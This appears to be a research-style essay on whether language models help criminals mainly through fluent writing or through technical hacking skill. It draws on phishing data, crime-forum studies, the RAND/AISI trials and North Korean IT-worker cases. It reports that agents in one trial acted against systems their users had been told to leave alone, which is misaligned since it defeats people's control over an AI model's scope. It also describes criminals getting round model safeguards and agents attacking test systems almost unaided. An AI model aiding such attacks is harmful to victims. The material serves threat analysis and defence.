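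The shutdown did not end phishing in Japan, though. Proofpoint's record count came in May, even though the service closed on 22–23 May and its domain count had already fallen. Reports of phishing impersonating brokers dropped from 73,911 in May to 29,895 in June, then rose to 55,023 in July. The kit clearly mattered a great deal, but its customers could replace it within weeks. Existing copies kept working until their licences expired, and other kits were on sale.

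### When delivery became harder

Japan's phishing reports fell sharply in February 2026. Kato mainly credits the disabling of botnets and malicious residential proxies, which are hijacked home devices that relay an attacker's traffic. Emails from China, which the council thinks mostly came through such networks, fell from about 70% of the total to about 5%. In June the council received 72,370 reports, barely a third of the 2025 monthly average, according to emailexpert's *Japan’s anti-phishing council ties June surge to hijacked ISP mailboxes*. That was despite a surge from about 10 June, when phishers began sending from hijacked mailboxes at Japanese internet providers.

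The number of phishing reports fell in 2026 when phishers lost one way of delivering email, and started to recover when they found another. The fall was larger than the rise in any single year, although language models had not become worse at Japanese. This fits the sceptics' view that delivery limits phishing more than wording does. But the number of reports doesn't measure how often people believed the emails that arrived, which is what fluency should improve.

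Residential proxies had also weakened a geographic barrier. Many Japanese services restrict connections from abroad, but an attacker who connects through a hijacked device in a Japanese home appears to be in Japan. The National Police Agency found that criminals used residential proxies in at least 1,918 of the 4,369 online-banking thefts in 2024, or 44%. Foreign attackers could therefore reach Japanese accounts more easily, regardless of how their emails were worded.

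### Follow the money instead of the messages

Losses are a better test of uplift than reports, and one figure supports the view that removing language barriers is the main uplift. In 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, losses from online-banking theft in Japan rose almost sixfold, from ¥1.5 billion to ¥8.7 billion. The police attribute about nine-tenths of such thefts in 2025 to phishing.

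Card fraud rose by 24%, in line with the number of reports. If better Japanese had made readers more trusting, card fraud should have surged too, because phishers ask for card numbers in much the same kind of email. Something specific to banks therefore seems a likelier cause. Kato names real-time phishing, in which the attacker uses the victim's one-time code on the bank's real site before it expires. But the police date the spread of this method to around 2019, so it does not fully explain a jump in 2023 either.

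After 2023, phishers sent far more messages without a matching rise in these losses. Combined losses from banking theft and card fraud fell from about ¥47,000 per phishing report in 2022 to ¥25,000 in 2025. This measure is rough, because some card fraud doesn't involve phishing and the number of reports depends on who chooses to send one, but it doesn't suggest that each message had become more profitable.

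Part of the bank losses came from phone calls. In a wave that began in autumn 2024, callers posed as banks, and some calls began with a recorded announcement before switching to a human voice. The callers asked company staff for an email address, sent a phishing link and talked the victim through the fake page, which a gang can do only if it already has someone who speaks Japanese.

Brokerage accounts are a large exception to the modest growth in losses. Criminals made about ¥741 billion of unauthorised trades through hijacked accounts in 2025. That figure counts both sales and purchases, so it is much larger than what victims lost. The brokers had made it hard to withdraw money to a stranger's bank account, but on many accounts a password was enough to trade. To profit without withdrawing victims' money, the criminals bought little-traded shares for themselves, used victims' accounts to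 push up the price, and then sold their own shares.

This opening mattered a lot, judging by the monthly figures. In April 2025 there were 62,878 reports of phishing that impersonated brokers and about ¥305 billion in unauthorised trades. July had only 12% fewer reports but 84% less unauthorised trading. From July, phishers increasingly sent fake requests to set up multi-factor authentication, which suggests that brokers were by then asking customers for more than a password. Phishers could still write Japanese as well as they had in April, but the passwords they stole had become less useful.

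Kato describes earlier waves with the same pattern. In 2021, criminals targeted life insurers that let customers change the account receiving a policy loan using only a password. In 2022, they targeted a phone payment service where they could log in as someone else and buy goods to resell. Both waves came before ChatGPT was widely available, and in both the weakness was the password.

### Fraud also rose where language was no obstacle

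Japanese police have found at least one gang that used generative AI to translate its scams into Japanese. The group, based in India, ran fake technical-support scams against Japanese people and also used AI to identify targets and create pop-up warnings. Indian police arrested six suspects in May 2025. In Japan, technical-support scam cases fell by 30% that year while losses rose by 40%, to about ¥1.4 billion, so the totals don't clearly show whether this fraud grew or declined.

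Losses in Japan from investment and romance scams on social media, where foreign gangs could benefit from fluent written Japanese, rose by 44% to about ¥183 billion. Losses from the category that includes the country's long-established phone frauds, where better grammar would not help, grew faster, almost doubling to ¥141 billion. The phone-fraud gangs recruit people through Japanese social media, and some recruits end up working in scams abroad.

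Phishing reports and fraud losses can also move in opposite directions. MLex's *Japan ransomware cases, internet-enabled fraud losses hit records* (2026) reports that losses from internet-enabled fraud rose by 45% in the first half of 2026, to ¥176 billion. Phishing reports fell sharply over the same period, so they were a poor measure of the harm from online fraud in Japan.

### Comparing Japan with another country

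Since fraud is rising for many reasons, a before-and-after comparison will credit language models with growth that would have happened anyway. Economists deal with this by subtracting the change in a place that the suspected cause did not affect, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (Japan after − Japan before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Suppose yearly losses rise from 10 to 25 in Japan and from 10 to 18 in an English-speaking country. Japan's losses rise by 15, but they would probably have risen by 8 even if the language barrier had not fallen, which leaves an effect of 7. If the countries start from very different levels, it makes more sense to divide one growth rate by the other.

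The calculation depends mainly on the assumption that the two places would otherwise have followed parallel trends. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) provides yearly losses reported in complaints about online crime, mostly from Americans. Comparing these losses with Japan's phishing reports gives a crude check.

| | Growth, 2020 to 2022 | Growth, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing reports in Japan | 4.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
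| Losses reported to the FBI | 2.5-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Japan's growth divided by US growth | 1.8 | 1.1 |

Phishing was already growing faster in Japan than in the United States before ChatGPT, and Japan's lead in growth then shrank. If removing the language barrier were the main cause of Japan's phishing, the ratio of Japanese to US growth should be higher after ChatGPT than before. Moving the later period to 2023–2025, which includes the busiest months of the CoGUI phishing kit, raises that period's ratio only to 1.2.

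This comparison sets a count of reports against a sum of money, and the result depends on the measure used. Between 2022 and 2025, Japan's combined losses from banking theft and card fraud rose 1.4-fold, while losses reported to the FBI doubled. Dividing 1.4 by 2 gives a ratio of 0.7, which would mean that fraud grew more slowly in Japan. But the Japanese losses leave out brokerage accounts. Including them would raise the ratio to 1.5 if victims lost 10% of the value of the unauthorised trades, a figure chosen only for illustration.

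Global phishing counts don't consistently support the fluency answer. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, observed 3.8 million attacks in 2025 against 3.76 million in 2024 (APWG, 2026), an increase of 1%, while Japan's reports grew by 43%. That difference fits the fluency answer, but it reversed in 2026. In June of that year, APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) recorded 425,808 attacks, the most in any month since April 2023, while Japan's reports were far below their 2025 level. If the 2025 difference were evidence that language models exposed Japan to more phishing, the 2026 difference would be evidence that they protected it.

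The two organisations also count different things. A thousand people can report the same email to the Japanese council, and publicity about phishing brings in more reports. APWG warns that some email systems stop users from forwarding phishing messages to the group because they look dangerous, so better filters can make phishing appear rarer than it is.

English-speaking countries are also a flawed comparison because many people who defraud Americans are not native English speakers, so models may have lowered a language barrier there too. Subtracting American growth would then remove part of the effect. Displacement causes the opposite error. When gangs move messages from the United States to Japan, the formula counts each one twice, as a fall in the United States and a rise in Japan, although the world total has not changed.

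The phishing trade has also expanded in English. Among Americans aged 60 and over, phishing and spoofing complaints to the FBI rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025. Some of that rise may reflect changes in how people classify or report these crimes, but it coincided with a wave of texts about unpaid road tolls. Some of these texts used Darcula, another kit popular with Chinese-speaking criminals, so the trade that supplied ready-made Japanese was supplying ready-made English too.

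Among English-language frauds, business email compromise should have benefited particularly from better writing. Some criminals had advertised for native English speakers to work on it. Losses reported to the FBI from this fraud rose from $1.8 billion in 2020 to $3.0 billion in 2025, but total reported losses rose fivefold, so its share fell from about 43% to 15%. Fluency could still have helped, since companies may have improved their payment checks and cryptocurrency investment scams grew enormously, but it evidently wasn't enough to make this the fastest-growing fraud.

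A better test would compare several languages. Finnish, Hungarian, Icelandic and Korean probably kept out more foreign criminals than Dutch did, and models became good at them at different times. If fluency drives fraud, losses should rise first in the languages that models learned first, and rise most in those that machine translation had handled worst. Researchers could also compare Quebec with the rest of Canada, which shares many of its banks and laws, although French is too widely spoken to have offered much protection. They would need consistently defined monthly losses from before 2022 and a way to separate kit-based campaigns from messages that people wrote themselves. One email provider serving all these countries could supply consistent message counts, but banks would have to supply the losses.

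### What the FBI's AI figures measure

For 2025, the FBI separately reported 22,364 complaints that mention AI, with losses of $893 million. These accounted for 2.2% of the year's 1,008,597 complaints and 4.3% of its $20.9 billion in losses.

| Crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Share of complaints | Losses in those complaints | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632m | 7.3% |
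| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | 2.7% | $19m | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30m | 1.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | $10m | 4.8% |
| All crimes | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893m | 4.3% |

These shares are low for the crimes that depend most on written messages, but victims are poorly placed to notice a model's writing. Someone who sees a celebrity's lips move out of time with the voice may suspect AI. A well-written email gives the victim no such clue, so the complaint won't mention AI even if a model wrote the email.

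The FBI makes a similar point about investment fraud. Total losses were far higher than losses in complaints that mentioned AI, and the FBI concludes from this that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That is quite possible, but the gap doesn't prove it, because the figures would look the same if most of these scammers had not used AI.

Some complaints may also mention AI even though the criminals used none, for example when a fake investment scheme promised profits from an AI trading program. And where criminals did use a model, the victim might have lost the money anyway. The $893 million probably understates the losses in cases where criminals used AI, but it could overstate the uplift. If scammers would have taken 90% of that sum without AI, the uplift in these cases was $89 million, or 0.4% of all reported losses.

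Investment-fraud complaints that mentioned AI involved average losses of about $145,000, compared with about $118,500 for investment fraud as a whole. This is only weak evidence that AI made those scams more effective, because people who lose more may investigate more thoroughly and be more likely to find signs of AI.

Counting model-written emails would not solve the problem either, because it would measure how much criminals use models rather than how much more they earn. Criminals' discussions at least give some idea of where they think models are useful. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 68,000 posts and 305,000 comments from fraud communities on Dread, an English-language forum on the dark web. It divided fraud into six stages, from acquiring technical tools to laundering the proceeds. Discussion of generative AI was concentrated in communities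 that share knowledge about hacking, stolen cards and fraud techniques. It was largely absent from those focused on forging identities, getting past banks' controls and laundering money. People may use models without discussing them, and Dread reveals little about the Chinese-speaking groups that target Japan. But the stages where criminals rarely discussed AI include cashing out, the step that had made Japanese brokerage accounts so attractive.

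## Do models give technical skill to criminals who lack it?

If language models now let beginners break into computer systems, the main uplift they give attackers may have little to do with language. Until the end of 2025, the evidence that they let beginners do this was weak. Beginners in a large trial struggled even with a chatbot's help, and beginners on crime forums complained that they couldn't get anything useful from models. But in April 2026, an AI agent completed the trial's tasks with almost no help from its user. Much less is known about how many unskilled criminals now use such agents successfully.

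### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

The main evidence that models help unskilled attackers comes from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. 574 accounts (69%) used Claude to develop attack capabilities, mostly malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to spread from one compromised computer to others on the same network (lateral movement).

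Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of ratings for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply their parts, so a single zero makes the total zero. If an attacker built working malware but had no known victim, and the ratings were 30, 30 and 0, multiplying would give 0, while adding gives 60. Guru and colleagues wanted such cases to stand out, and they say the score measures how concerning a case is, not whether an attack would succeed.

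The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. If investigators got better at finding serious cases, the share would rise even without a change in attackers' behavior.

Between the two halves, phishing fell by 8.6% and the development of attack capabilities fell by 12%. Attackers did more inside networks they had already entered, such as listing user accounts (up 8.9%) and stealing data automatically (up 6.2%). So the shift was from preparing attacks to carrying them out, rather than from messages to technical work. Anthropic considers this important because work inside a network used to require technical knowledge.

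In the study, attackers' technical sophistication correlated only weakly with the rest of their risk score (r = 0.28). If both followed a bell curve, an attacker more skilled than 84% of the others would be expected to outscore only about 61% of them on the rest of the score. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, adds that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Guru and colleagues conclude that the attackers who gain most from AI are not necessarily the more sophisticated ones.

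The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. There is no similar group of attackers without a model, so we don't know how weak the correlation would have been anyway. Unskilled criminals could already rent or copy tools that used many techniques. Anthropic also included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, which could have weakened the correlation. An unskilled person who asks Claude for simple malware and soon gives up leaves little to study. The unskilled people who were included had probably got further than most, which would make skill look less important than it is.

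The study doesn't allow a comparison of technical help with language help either. Anthropic selected the accounts because they were involved in hacking, so the sample includes few ordinary scams, and it covers only Anthropic's users. The 69% therefore describes what a group of hackers wanted from Claude, and the figure for criminals in general could be very different.

In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic went further and said that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Its cases include a politically motivated hacker using stolen access to AI models, several criminals who wanted money, and a Russian espionage operator. Each attacked many victims in campaigns that Anthropic thinks would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. In one case, criminals used a single stolen developer credential to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about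 three hours. In another, they stole data belonging to about 200 customers of a software company, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

An expert who can use a model in place of colleagues has gained labour rather than skill. The Russian operator is an example, since Anthropic links the campaign to an established state hacking group. The criminals are harder to classify. One of them left a server address and several passwords exposed, which might suggest that the model supplied skill the attacker lacked, but skilled criminals make careless mistakes too. These cases are also unusual, so they show what some attackers can do with a model but not what most achieve.

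### What criminals tell each other

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* after reading criminals' own discussions. They used a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from crime forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 threads that mentioned AI between November 2022 and December 2025, and analysed about 3,200 of them closely.

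People who could already program said that models saved them time, mostly on programming unrelated to crime. Beginners got little out of the models and did better with the ready-made scripts that have long circulated on these forums. Forum members often said this was because you have to understand code to notice the model's mistakes and tell it what to fix. Chatbots marketed to criminals did not solve the problem. People who said they had developed one of the best-known ones admitted that it was just ChatGPT without the restrictions.

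Hughes and colleagues also argue that a lack of technical skill rarely held cybercrime back. Most attackers reuse other people's code, and a criminal business depends more on administration, customers and getting paid. They found that AI made the most difference where criminals already relied on automation, such as in fake social media accounts, junk websites that earn advertising money and some romance scams. They consider using AI to produce phishing emails, conversations and other routine material a far larger development than any in hacking. This favours fluency and labour over technical skill as the main uplift, although they say their data offer little direct insight into how professional fraudsters use AI.

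Hughes and colleagues later added posts up to 10 July 2026. From January, forum members adopted Claude for programming in large numbers, much as legitimate software companies did. Beginners continued to complain, and the researchers again concluded that only already skilled people used these tools effectively. The update covered only 575 threads, so it is less thorough than the main study.

A beginner who succeeds with a model has little reason to say so on a public forum, and the collection does not cover invitation-only groups. Hughes and colleagues reply that success normally creates a market, so if models were turning beginners into hackers, someone should be selling guides or tools based on the method. They found hardly any. This argument is good for chatbots but weaker for agents, because someone who can tell an agent what to do may not need to buy anything. The researchers saw this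 when people asked for bots that browse online shops, and others usually told them to use a mainstream company's agent.

Safeguards also explain some of the beginners' frustration. By late 2024, forum members found that tricks for getting around a model's restrictions usually worked for only a few days or a week. They could download models without safeguards, but these were slower and less capable. The forums therefore show what beginners could achieve with the help they could get, which may be less than they could have achieved with the best models without safeguards.

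The study of Dread by Sundriyal and colleagues is relevant to the same argument but provides less evidence about beginners. They searched posts and comments up to January 2026 for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "deepfake", and found 1,102 that mentioned AI.

| Subject of the community | Posts and comments | Mentioning AI | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools | 65,332 | 682 | 10.4 |
| Stolen cards and data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.9 |
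| Fraud techniques | 171,290 | 286 | 1.7 |
| Forged identities | 16,645 | 30 | 1.8 |
| Defrauding banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Laundering money | 11,231 | 5 | 0.4 |

Only eight of the 1,102 mentions came from the last two communities, where members discuss carrying out bank fraud and cashing out, partly because these communities are small. At the average rate for the whole collection, they would have had about 52 mentions, or about 24 if the hacking community is left out of the average. Members there therefore mentioned AI at between a sixth and a third of the average rate. Per post, the communities for forged identities mentioned AI slightly more often than those for fraud techniques.

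The study did not separate beginners from experts, so it can't show who gains. The concentration of AI discussion in the hacking community fits the view that models give criminals technical skill fairly well, since people go there to learn about and build tools. The figures do count against the idea that models had transformed every stage of fraud by early 2026. Sundriyal and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the later stages had little use for AI, were slow to adopt it or discussed it elsewhere.

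### Beginners and experts in trials

A trial can avoid some of these problems by giving similar people the same tasks, some with a model and some without. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that RAND, a US research organisation, ran for the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, some of them novices and others with technical backgrounds, attempted simulated attacks. Half could use leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

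Participants could attempt three complete attacks, each with several steps. Almost nobody finished the two harder ones, with or without a model. On the easiest, a model raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with a model, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. We would expect this pattern if models mainly helped people who lacked skill.

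However, the differences were generally not statistically significant. If half the participants were novices, about 39 in each group, hypothetical completion rates of 20% without a model and 38% with one would give the 18-point difference a 95% interval of about −2 to +38 points. The gap between novices and technical participants is even less certain. The speed figures have a further weakness because they cover only people who finished, and the novices who finished without a model were probably unusually able.

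Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think the models gave them some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. The models refused some requests from half of their users, and 40% of those users had to follow up three or more times. A criminal using a mainstream model would face similar delays.

The results were very different a few months later, when Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Using models available in April 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the original trial had eight hours. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they intervened only when a process got stuck.

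The models had improved, and people could now also use them as agents. Someone using a chatbot has to run each command, describe the result and decide which suggestion to trust. An agent does all of this itself, so its user needs little more than a goal. A beginner who wants stolen data therefore doesn't need to learn to hack.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports a similar result from AISI's tests of seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on simulated networks. Letting a model process ten times as much text improved its performance by up to 59%, and the operator needed no particular technical skill to benefit. An unskilled attacker could therefore make up for some missing skill by spending more money.

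RAND's follow-up shows that tasks that nearly everyone failed in 2025, including people with technical backgrounds, no longer required expertise a few months later. It still does not show that beginners can attack real companies, because the researchers operated the agent themselves and nobody was defending the target systems. In at least one attempt, the model also built on progress that a different model had already made.

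People with relevant experience can still add a lot when the task is less clearly defined. For *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. They paired the testers by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair access to Claude Code, running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Everyone had eight hours to find as many weaknesses as possible in a simulated company network, and serious weaknesses earned more points. The researchers also ran Claude Code alone.

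| | Testers with a model | Testers without | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 | – |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | – |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |

The mean score was about 2.5 times as high with a model, and model usage cost an average of about $7.50 per tester. The effect was fairly reliable, since the person with the model scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. The median was more than four times as high with a model, but the best score came from someone working without one. That suggests the weaker testers gained most, though a single top score is weak evidence. All 40 testers broke into the outer part of the network, so none was a complete beginner.

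The agent working alone scored higher than the average tester who used it, but never reached the internal network. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that people and models achieve more together. But they ran the agent only once, and it might have reached the network on another run. If the result is typical, it may differ from RAND's because RAND set specific challenges, whereas this agent had to choose which of many openings to pursue. A beginner would struggle to help with that choice.

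The testers also had trouble controlling the agent. Fifteen of the 20 who used a model acted against systems they had been told to leave alone, compared with two of the 20 who worked without one. Criminals aren't bound by such limits, but an agent that strays into unrelated systems gives defenders more chances to notice it.

Reports on NeuroGrid, a much larger hacking contest, disagree about which teams benefit from AI. Over three days, 120 teams with AI agents and 958 without them attempted 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of the AI teams completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the others, and that the advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, instead reports sizeable gains for experienced teams and weaker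 outcomes for less-skilled ones.

Both articles describe the same contest. Part of the problem is that it ranked teams by their results, which don't measure their skill beforehand. More than half of the human-only teams completed nothing, so their median score was zero. Relative to that median, any AI team that completed even one challenge did infinitely better. Teams also chose whether to use AI, and those that did may have been more capable or committed. Hack The Box, which ran the contest, says the benefits of AI are not automatic. That is plausible, but the company sells training and benefits if employers believe it.

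### Timing, population and method

The trial results changed between 2025 and 2026 because the tools changed. The change in tools also helps reconcile some of the other evidence. In October 2025, when RAND's novices were still struggling with chatbots, OpenAI said it had seen no novel offensive capabilities. The Dread posts and the main Cambridge collection also predate the agents that RAND tested in April 2026.

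But timing can't explain much of the disagreement between Anthropic and the Cambridge researchers, because the Cambridge posts cover the whole period of Anthropic's accounts, from March 2025 to March 2026. The people in the two studies were using different tools during that year. Four-fifths of Anthropic's accounts used Claude Code, whereas forum members in 2025 hardly discussed using agents to run their operations. Anthropic may have been watching early adopters whose methods had not yet reached the public forums.

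The two studies also miss different beginners. Anthropic's study is likely to lack those who give up quickly, because they leave too little to analyse, so it probably overstates what a typical beginner achieves. The forums are likely to understate it, because beginners who succeed have no need to ask for help and may not post there.

The same person could look different in each study. Suppose a beginner gets Claude to write malware that then fails on every target. Anthropic might rate the account as medium risk because the intent was clear and the model helped. On a forum, the same person would be another newcomer complaining that the code doesn't work. Neither study would be wrong, because Anthropic scores how worrying an attempt is and forum members talk about whether it worked.

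The most likely explanation for the conflicting evidence up to the end of 2025 seems to be that unskilled attackers were attempting more with models than they were achieving. RAND's follow-up makes it much harder to believe that this is still true, at least for poorly defended systems with known flaws. The Cambridge update is the best evidence that it is still true, but it covers only about three months after April 2026, and criminals may need longer to change their habits.

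How much an agent helps a beginner also depends on what the beginner could have used instead. If a ready-made script works, an agent that writes a new one adds little. When no existing script fits, the beginner previously had to find someone more skilled to write one, as Sperisen and colleagues point out, but an agent can now do so on demand. The uplift should therefore be greatest against unusual or obscure systems.

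### The rise in autumn 2026

Attacks did increase soon afterwards. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October (about 52 a day), compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (fewer than 7 a day). Many of the new breaches are thought to involve AI.

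The timing fits the spread of capable agents. The NCSC said attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. In July, AISI reported that recent freely downloadable models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, models comparable to those in RAND's follow-up would have become freely downloadable by November at the latest. Companies that ban accounts can't see attackers who run such models on their own computers, so studies like Anthropic's may miss a growing share of attackers.

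This eightfold rise in break-ins is the strongest sign so far that technical help from models is causing harm on a large scale, and better wording is unlikely to explain it. It is much weaker evidence that models are helping beginners. Breach reports count victims rather than attackers, and one flaw in a widely used product can produce hundreds of reports. The NCSC described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new. The rise could mean that many unskilled people had started hacking, or that existing hackers were each attacking eight times as many targets.

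## Does the gain go to non-native speakers or to unskilled ones?

Weaker attackers should gain most from language models whether the main uplift is fluency or technical skill, but the weakness is limited fluency in the first case and lack of skill in the second. Official forecasts rarely distinguish non-native speakers from unskilled attackers, and the best-known criminal case involves workers who were apparently both. Studies of lawful work separate the two groups better and suggest that inexperience matters more, at least among people whose English is already good.

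### A large gain from a low base

In January 2024 the NCSC rated how much AI would help three groups of attackers over the next two years. Its ratings, from lowest to highest, are "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift".

| Activity | Highly capable states | Other capable states, their suppliers and organised crime | Less-skilled attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
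| Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant (from low base) |
| Malware and other tools | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate (from low base) |
| Spreading through a network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The only gain rated "significant" is in social engineering by the least skilled attackers. If that gain comes from avoiding translation mistakes, it should go to non-native speakers at every skill level, and not to a British teenager who phishes British people.

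The words "from low base" also matter because a large relative gain can still be small in absolute terms. The attacker who went from $10 a week to $50 had a fivefold increase, which was only $40 more a week.

| | Victims without a model | Victims with a model | Ratio | Extra victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Expert | 50 | 70 | 1.4 | 20 |

The expert finds more than twice as many extra victims as the novice, but novices as a group may still be the greater threat to the public. Novices account for most of the extra victims if they outnumber experts by more than 2.5 to 1, and for 160 of every 180 if there are 20 novices per expert. The NCSC did not say whether its ratings were relative or absolute, or how many people it thought were in each group.

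Novices' low starting point may also explain why the forecast seems to contradict itself. Its table gives novices a moderate gain in malware and other tools, but according to the text, any limited gain in developing malware would very probably go only to attackers who were already capable. Both could be true if a novice goes from having no malware to having bad malware, because that gain is large relative to where the novice started but small by anyone else's standards.

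In its May 2025 report, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the NCSC again expected novices to gain from a low base. It predicted that skilled criminals would get around the safeguards on existing models and sell access to the resulting tools. In that case, some of the novices' gain goes to the sellers. If a novice earns an extra $1,000 a month by using a tool that costs $600 a month to rent, the seller receives most of the benefit.

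The later assessment covers only intrusion into computer systems and does not mention translation or grammar. It describes the discovery and use of software flaws as probably the most significant development. It predicted that, in the near term, only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations, and it described fully automated advanced attacks as unlikely by 2027. In the April 2026 trial, an agent broke into test systems with almost no human help, which suggests that the assessment underestimated how soon an operator could succeed without expertise, although nobody was defending those systems.

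### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea places IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities and takes most of their pay. Anthropic notes that before language models, these workers needed years of specialised training, which limited how many the regime could send out. In its August 2025 misuse report, Anthropic concluded that AI had removed this limit. The workers it caught using Claude apparently could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without help, yet they were passing technical interviews and satisfying their employers.

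Anthropic illustrated both gaps with simulated requests. In one, a worker asks what the address of a database means. In another, the worker doesn't understand a colleague's cheerful message about the first picnic of the season.

The report also breaks down what the workers used Claude for.

| Task | Share of activity |
|---|---|
| Frontend development (the part of a website that users see) | 61% |
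| General programming and scripting | 26% |
| Interview preparation | 10% |
| Backend development (servers and databases) | 3% |

Programming therefore made up 90% of the activity. Emails and chat messages have no row of their own, although Anthropic says the workers relied on Claude for those too. Requests for help with them may have been rare, or Anthropic may have counted them under other headings. For example, a request to explain some code to a client involves both programming and English.

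The large share of programming requests does not show that skill was a larger barrier than English, or that help with it was worth more. Programmers need code every working day, while an interview takes an hour, and Anthropic found that about 80% of the use was consistent with someone who already had a job. Programming would dominate the requests even if poor English had kept most applicants from being hired.

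The shares reveal little, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a team attends 100 interviews for jobs that pay $6,000 a month. Help with English lets it pass 10 interviews instead of 2, and help with code means employers fire each worker after six months instead of one.

| Help from the model | Jobs won | Months in each job | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | $12,000 |
| English only | 10 | 1 | $60,000 |
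| Code only | 2 | 6 | $72,000 |
| Both | 10 | 6 | $360,000 |

Help with English multiplies the team's income by five, nearly as much as help with code, which multiplies it by six. Yet the team might send nine times as many requests about code as about English.

The breakdown doesn't prove that the workers lacked technical skill, either, because a good programmer with too many jobs would also hand most of the code to a model. CrowdStrike, a US security company quoted by Tom's Hardware, says the North Korean workers probably hold three or four jobs at once and aren't fluent in English, which makes tools for communicating in English "especially crucial" to them. Fortune (2025) reports that CrowdStrike also found workers using AI to guide their answers in interviews and to pass coding tests. Its investigators therefore saw AI help with both language and technical skill, but they stressed language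 more than Anthropic did.

If CrowdStrike's description is typical, skilled workers may have gained more money than unskilled ones. At $6,000 a month per job, a skilled worker who goes from one job to four earns an extra $18,000 a month, while an unskilled worker who couldn't hold any job before and now holds one earns an extra $6,000. The unskilled worker gains more in relative terms, having started from zero, but the regime would get three times as much from helping the skilled one.

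Governments still describe the workforce as skilled. The *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Finance, draws on information from several countries and says the workers often have high-level IT skills. Anthropic saw only workers who used Claude, and those who needed the most help would have left the most evidence of needing it. The workforce could easily include both the experts in the alert and the beginners in Anthropic's report.

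The alert also tells employers to look for odd phrasing that suggests bad machine translation, while warning that language models can hide it. The alert may include this advice because some workers still submit clumsy profiles even though better tools are available, or officials may have carried it over from earlier warnings.

Hayden McKenzie, an independent researcher, persuaded one group of workers to let him into its internal chats. *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) describes a cell that divides its staff into developers, who do the technical work, and "callers", whom it chooses for their spoken English. One new caller had no technical skills and had never attended an interview. Within days the cell had booked her to meet a client's chief executive. Her colleagues had used ChatGPT to write her invented biography and a timed five-minute introduction.

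A language model had thus helped with the script, but the cell still needed an English speaker. This suggests that, at least for this cell, live speech remained a barrier after writing had become easy. Mascellino (2026), in *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms*, reports that the company Nisos infiltrated a cell that relied on AI in interviews, so practice varies between cells. The caller fits neither of the usual accounts of who benefits. She was unskilled, but the cell wanted her for her English, and other people supplied the code.

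North Korean workers also still buy both kinds of help from people. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) says that they pay Americans to appear on camera and sit for interviews. They also hire freelancers, usually from Pakistan, India, Nigeria or nearby countries, to do the programming for a fraction of the salary. Some of this spending would be hard to explain if models had fully removed both barriers.

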